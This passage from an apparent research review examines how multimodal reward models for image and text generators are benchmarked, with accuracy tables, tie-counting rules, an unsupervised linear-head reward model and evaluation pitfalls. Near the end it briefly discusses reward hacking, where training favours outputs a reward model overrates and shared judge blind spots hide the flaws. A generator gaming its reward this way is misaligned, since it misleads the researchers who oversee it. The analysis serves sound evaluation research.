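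The same paper found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, a popular training dataset. Models fully trained on RLAIF-V were right on 80% of those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models trained on none of it. On the remaining pairs, the fully trained models were no more accurate than the others.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 expert-labelled comparisons of written answers. Its successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), also covers models that produce images. It has four tasks with 1,000 pairs each: generating images, editing images, producing text mixed with images (such as an illustrated story), and reasoning about images.

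For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues began by removing easy pairs. Nine VLMs judged every pair twice, with the order of the outputs swapped, and the researchers discarded a pair if at least 90% of the judgements agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made which output. The researchers also dropped pairs with widely differing ratings, no clear preference or a tied vote. About half the pairs remained, and agreement on those for image generation was 95.3%.

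Reasoning questions have correct answers, so the annotators checked each response separately. The preferred response in each pair has the right answer, and all three annotators found no major errors in its reasoning. The other has a wrong answer, or reaches the right one through faulty reasoning.

Reward models should score lower on MMRB2's image-generation pairs than on ordinary pairs, because the benchmark excludes easy ones. It also excludes the pairs on which people disagreed most, so a high score doesn't show that a reward model handles differences in taste well.

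### The best scores

Gemini 3 Pro reached 74.4% on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs in Hu and colleagues' tests. Papers were still quoting that figure in April 2026, although *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) had already reported 80.2% from a much smaller model. MJ1 is a VLM that describes each image, lists the claims in each response and checks them against its descriptions before it gives a score. Training also rewarded it for giving the same verdict when the two responses swapped places. Before this training, it chose the first response about twice as often as the second.

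| Accuracy on MMRB2 (%) | Image generation | Editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| RubricRM (one model per task) | 72.0 | 75.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageReward | 54.0 | – | – | – |

With 1,000 pairs, a score of 74% has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. MJ1's lead on image generation is large enough to be real. On GenAI-Bench, *HPSv3++* reports 76.3%, slightly above the 74.1% that Kan and colleagues report for RubricRM.

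The averages hide some differences that matter for training. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of image-generation pairs when the images came from different generators, but on only 70.4% when they came from the same one. The lower figure is more relevant to reinforcement learning, which compares images from a single generator. Accuracy also varied with the source of the prompts, and the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* reports only 47% to 66% on those from WISE, a test that requires knowledge of the world.

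On the reasoning task, judges strongly favoured responses that contained images. When only one of the two responses had an image, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time if that response was better, and 38.9% of the time if the text-only response was better. A majority vote over nine judgements raised the best models' accuracy by only about one point, which suggests that many of their errors are consistent rather than random.

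### The scoring rules can change the result

Hu and colleagues let VLMs see both outputs together. A reward model for reinforcement learning, however, usually scores each image separately, so it can give both the same score. Researchers differ in how they count these ties. *VIEScore2* (2026) counts a tie or an unreadable answer as half right. By this rule, GPT-5.6-terra reached 61.4% on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs when it scored images separately, with 285 ties and 59 unreadable answers. Leaving those pairs out would raise its accuracy to about 67%.

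*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) leaves ties out of its main results for image generation. Its reward model, TRM, first writes a list of things to check for each image, and it scored 67.9% with ties excluded. How the images are compared can matter even more than how ties are treated. On MMRB2's editing pairs, Qwen3.5-9B scored 64.4% when Kan and colleagues had it compare the two images directly, and 30.9% when Bai and colleagues had it score each one separately. Random guessing would give about 50%, so ties probably counted as errors in the lower figure.

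### Does a higher score mean a more useful reward model?

Hu and colleagues tested this with best-of-n selection. For each of MMRB2's four tasks, they used two generators to produce eight outputs per prompt and had seven VLMs choose the best through knockout tournaments. VLMs with higher MMRB2 scores chose better outputs, with a correlation above 0.8 for every task and generator. When GPT-5 chose the images, the image generator FLUX's score on a test of complex prompts rose from 73% to 79%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) also reports a high correlation between text-only reward models' scores on its benchmark and their performance in later use.

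These correlations show that a benchmark can separate weak judges from strong ones, but they are weaker evidence that it can rank two good reward models that learned from different data. On MMRB2's editing pairs, TRM scored 58.2%, well ahead of the 53.3% scored by EditScore-72B, a reward model eight times its size. But when Bai and colleagues used each of them to train the same image editor, the results were almost the same, at 4.52 and 4.51 on one editing test. Conversely, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that RationalRewards worked better as a reward than the VLM that had written its rationales, although the two were level on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs.

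### A reward model that learns from altered captions

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* examines this gap most closely. Its researchers built reward models without any human preference labels by adding a linear head to Qwen3-VL, a VLM whose own weights stayed frozen. The head averages the VLM's internal numbers over all the tokens in a response and combines them into one score:

$$s(y)=w\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y}h_t$$

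Here $h_t$ is the list of internal numbers for token $t$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in response $y$, and $w$ is the list of weights that the head learns. With the smallest VLM, $w$ has only 2,048 entries. The numbers in $h_t$ come from a middle or later layer, but not the last, which gave worse results. The researchers used a labelled benchmark to choose the layer, so people's labels did play a small part.

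Each training pair consists of an existing caption and either an altered copy or another image's caption. To alter a caption, a program might change "two red cups" to "three red cups", replace the end with text from another caption, or reorder and drop sentences. The head learns to score the original higher, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Making all 22,000 pairs takes ten seconds.

Changing a word or two in a caption preserves its author and style, and usually its length, so the head can't use these to tell the two versions apart. When the researchers instead paired human captions with captions written by the VLM, the head apparently learned to recognise human writing. It was right on only 36% of Multimodal RewardBench's pairs, and the captions it chose contained more hallucinations than captions chosen at random.

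With the largest VLM, the head trained on altered captions reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, and was about level with GPT-4o on the other two benchmarks. On MMRB2, however, the same VLM did better when it wrote its verdicts, averaging 64.6% over the four tasks against 59.9% for the head. The head's main advantage is that it takes little compute to train and run.

### Two heads with the same score

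The researchers then trained two heads on different parts of the same data. One learned from changes that lowered CLIP's measure of how well the caption matched the image. The other learned from changes that barely affected this measure, often because they came after the point where CLIP cuts off a long caption.

The two heads looked interchangeable on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, where they were right 59.7% and 60.3% of the time. But on VL-RewardBench, the second head did better on hallucination pairs (78.4% against 72.0%), and the first did better on reasoning pairs (63.4% against 56.8%).

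The mathematics of the head explains how this can happen. Let $d$ be the difference between the averaged internal numbers of the better response and those of the worse one. If training includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the best weights satisfy:

$$w^*=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\,w^*\!\cdot d)\,d\big]$$

The number $\beta$ scales the scores, and $\sigma(-\beta\,w^*\cdot d)$ is the probability the head gives to the wrong choice. The weights are therefore an average of the differences in the training pairs, in which pairs with a higher probability of the wrong choice count for more. Training on other differences gives other weights. A benchmark records only which response in each pair gets the higher score, so two very different sets of weights can get the same result.

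A category's score can also depend on something other than what the category is meant to measure. On Multimodal RewardBench's safety and bias pairs, the head on the smallest VLM was right 99.8% of the time, while one on a larger VLM was right only 18.7% of the time. The researchers traced this to length, because the first head tended to favour short responses and the second long ones, so they left this category out when they compared the two heads.

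### Learning from the generator's own mistakes

Next, the researchers replaced the altered captions with the generator's own outputs. The generator produces several outputs for a prompt, an automatic verifier marks each one as right or wrong, and the head learns to score the right ones higher.

For captions, the verifier was CHAIR, which uses a list of the objects in each photograph to check whether a caption mentions any that aren't there. The researchers collected 3,462 pairs, mostly from questions with known answers and the rest from captions, then used the new head to choose the best of 16 captions. The share of captions mentioning at least one absent object fell 5.1 points, from about 37% for the VLM's default captions to 32%. Heads trained on altered captions had brought no improvement. A perfect choice among the 16 would have brought the share below 8%.

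Qwen-Image made 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked the objects in each picture and their number, colours and positions. A picture chosen at random passed 76.5% of the time. Choosing with a head trained on 3,000 pairs labelled by the detector raised the pass rate by 5.4 points, though this gain is uncertain (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3). Choosing with a head trained only on altered captions lowered the pass rate by 6.5 points.

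The new caption head nevertheless did worse on VL-RewardBench, with 61.5% accuracy against 67.9% for the head it replaced. The detailed results include exceptions to the abstract's statement that scores fell on every benchmark. On MMRB2's reasoning pairs, the new head scored 53.9% and the old one 53.3%. With a larger VLM, continuing training from the old head raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 68.0% to 69.0%.

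CHAIR was used both to label the caption pairs and to measure the result, so the captions mention fewer absent objects but aren't necessarily more accurate or informative in other ways. The detector was used in the same two ways for images. Anyone with the detector could also use it to choose the images directly, so a head like this is most useful where the verifier is slow or unavailable.

The gains also came from choosing among finished outputs, not from training the generator. When the researchers trained a VLM with DPO, pairs labelled by the verifier reduced hallucinations no more than random pairs did. Training Qwen-Image on selected pictures it had generated brought no clear improvement either. These results support using the loop for best-of-n, but they don't show that it produces a better reward for reinforcement learning.

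### Why a benchmark can miss an improvement

A benchmark contains a fixed set of pairs, often from other models, while a reward model in use has to catch the mistakes that the current generator makes. Suppose one reward model is right on 95% of pairs that differ in colour and 55% of those that differ in number, while another is right on 75% of both. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of each kind, both reward models score 75%. But if 90% of the generator's mistakes are in number, the first is right only 59% of the time and the second 75%. Once training has fixed the generator's counting mistakes, the first may become the better choice.

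Choosing the best of many outputs is also a different task from judging pairs. A reward model can judge most pairs correctly and still give its highest score to the one bad picture in a set of 16.

A reward model's usefulness also depends on the alternatives. For questions with short answers, the simplest alternative is to take the generator's most common answer. In one experiment from the same paper, that answer was wrong for 32% of the questions, and choosing with a reward model was 7 to 11 points more accurate. The head on the smaller VLM did better than the one on the larger VLM, despite scoring lower on VL-RewardBench. On other sets of questions, taking the most common answer worked better than using a reward model.

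### Testing a reward model in use

The most direct test is to train two copies of a generator that differ only in their reward model, then have people compare the images without knowing which copy made them. The comparison should include the original generator, because both copies may have become worse than it. The user study for HPSv3++ left it out. The comparison should also cover several stages of training, since a reward model that brings quick gains may be easier to exploit later. Measuring a preference to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 400 independent comparisons, and repeating the training with different random seeds multiplies the work.

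Votes on a live service such as Arena are better evidence of what users want than a fixed benchmark is, but they don't show why a generator won.

Tests of specific requirements can reveal problems that overall preferences miss. For example, people may prefer the images made with the new reward model even if those images show the wrong number of objects more often, which a separate counting test would detect. These tests are more convincing when the checker was not part of the reward.

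Many researchers use a VLM in place of people for the final comparison. Both Ban and colleagues and *ReCAST* (2026) gave Gemini-3.5-flash the judging instructions from MMRB2 and showed it each pair of images in both orders. Swapping the order cancels out a preference for the first image, but not a preference for strong colours.

Model judges are also better at some questions than others. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) compared several VLMs' scores for 200 edited images with the average scores of four people. The best VLM's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's on whether an edit correctly carried out an instruction that required reasoning. The VLM the researchers selected reached only 0.41 on whether the image looked plausible. This may be partly because most images got similar plausibility scores, which makes them hard to rank. Still, it's a concern for tests of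 reward models, because reward hacking often produces implausible details such as extra limbs.

### When one model family does everything

Model judges are least informative when they have the same weaknesses as the reward model. In the *HPSv3++* experiments, models from the Qwen family filtered the prompts, made the images, helped to filter the labels (including those in the test set) and provided the starting point for the reward model. A high score on that test set therefore partly measures agreement among Qwen models. For RationalRewards, the model that wrote the rationales, the reward model and one of the trained generators were all Qwen models. Both papers also use tests from outside the Qwen family, which makes their results more convincing.

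Suppose a reward model and a judge each miss an extra cup in 30% of the pictures that contain one. If their mistakes are independent, the judge will still catch 70% of the reward model's mistakes, but if they miss the cup in the same pictures, it will catch none. Training makes this worse because it favours the kinds of picture that the reward model overrates. A judge that is 90% accurate on ordinary pictures could then be wrong about most of these, and the final test would wrongly show an improvement.

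Using a judge from another company helps, though different VLMs are trained on similar web data and may make some of the same mistakes. Ban and colleagues' generators had lower win rates with GPT-5.4 as the judge than with Gemini, perhaps partly because the researchers had used Gemini's verdicts to choose which stage of training to report. The judges' accuracy on MMRB2 can't show which of them agrees more with people about the new generators' pictures, because MMRB2 contains none of those pictures. Researchers can test this by having people judge a sample of them and checking how often each model agrees.
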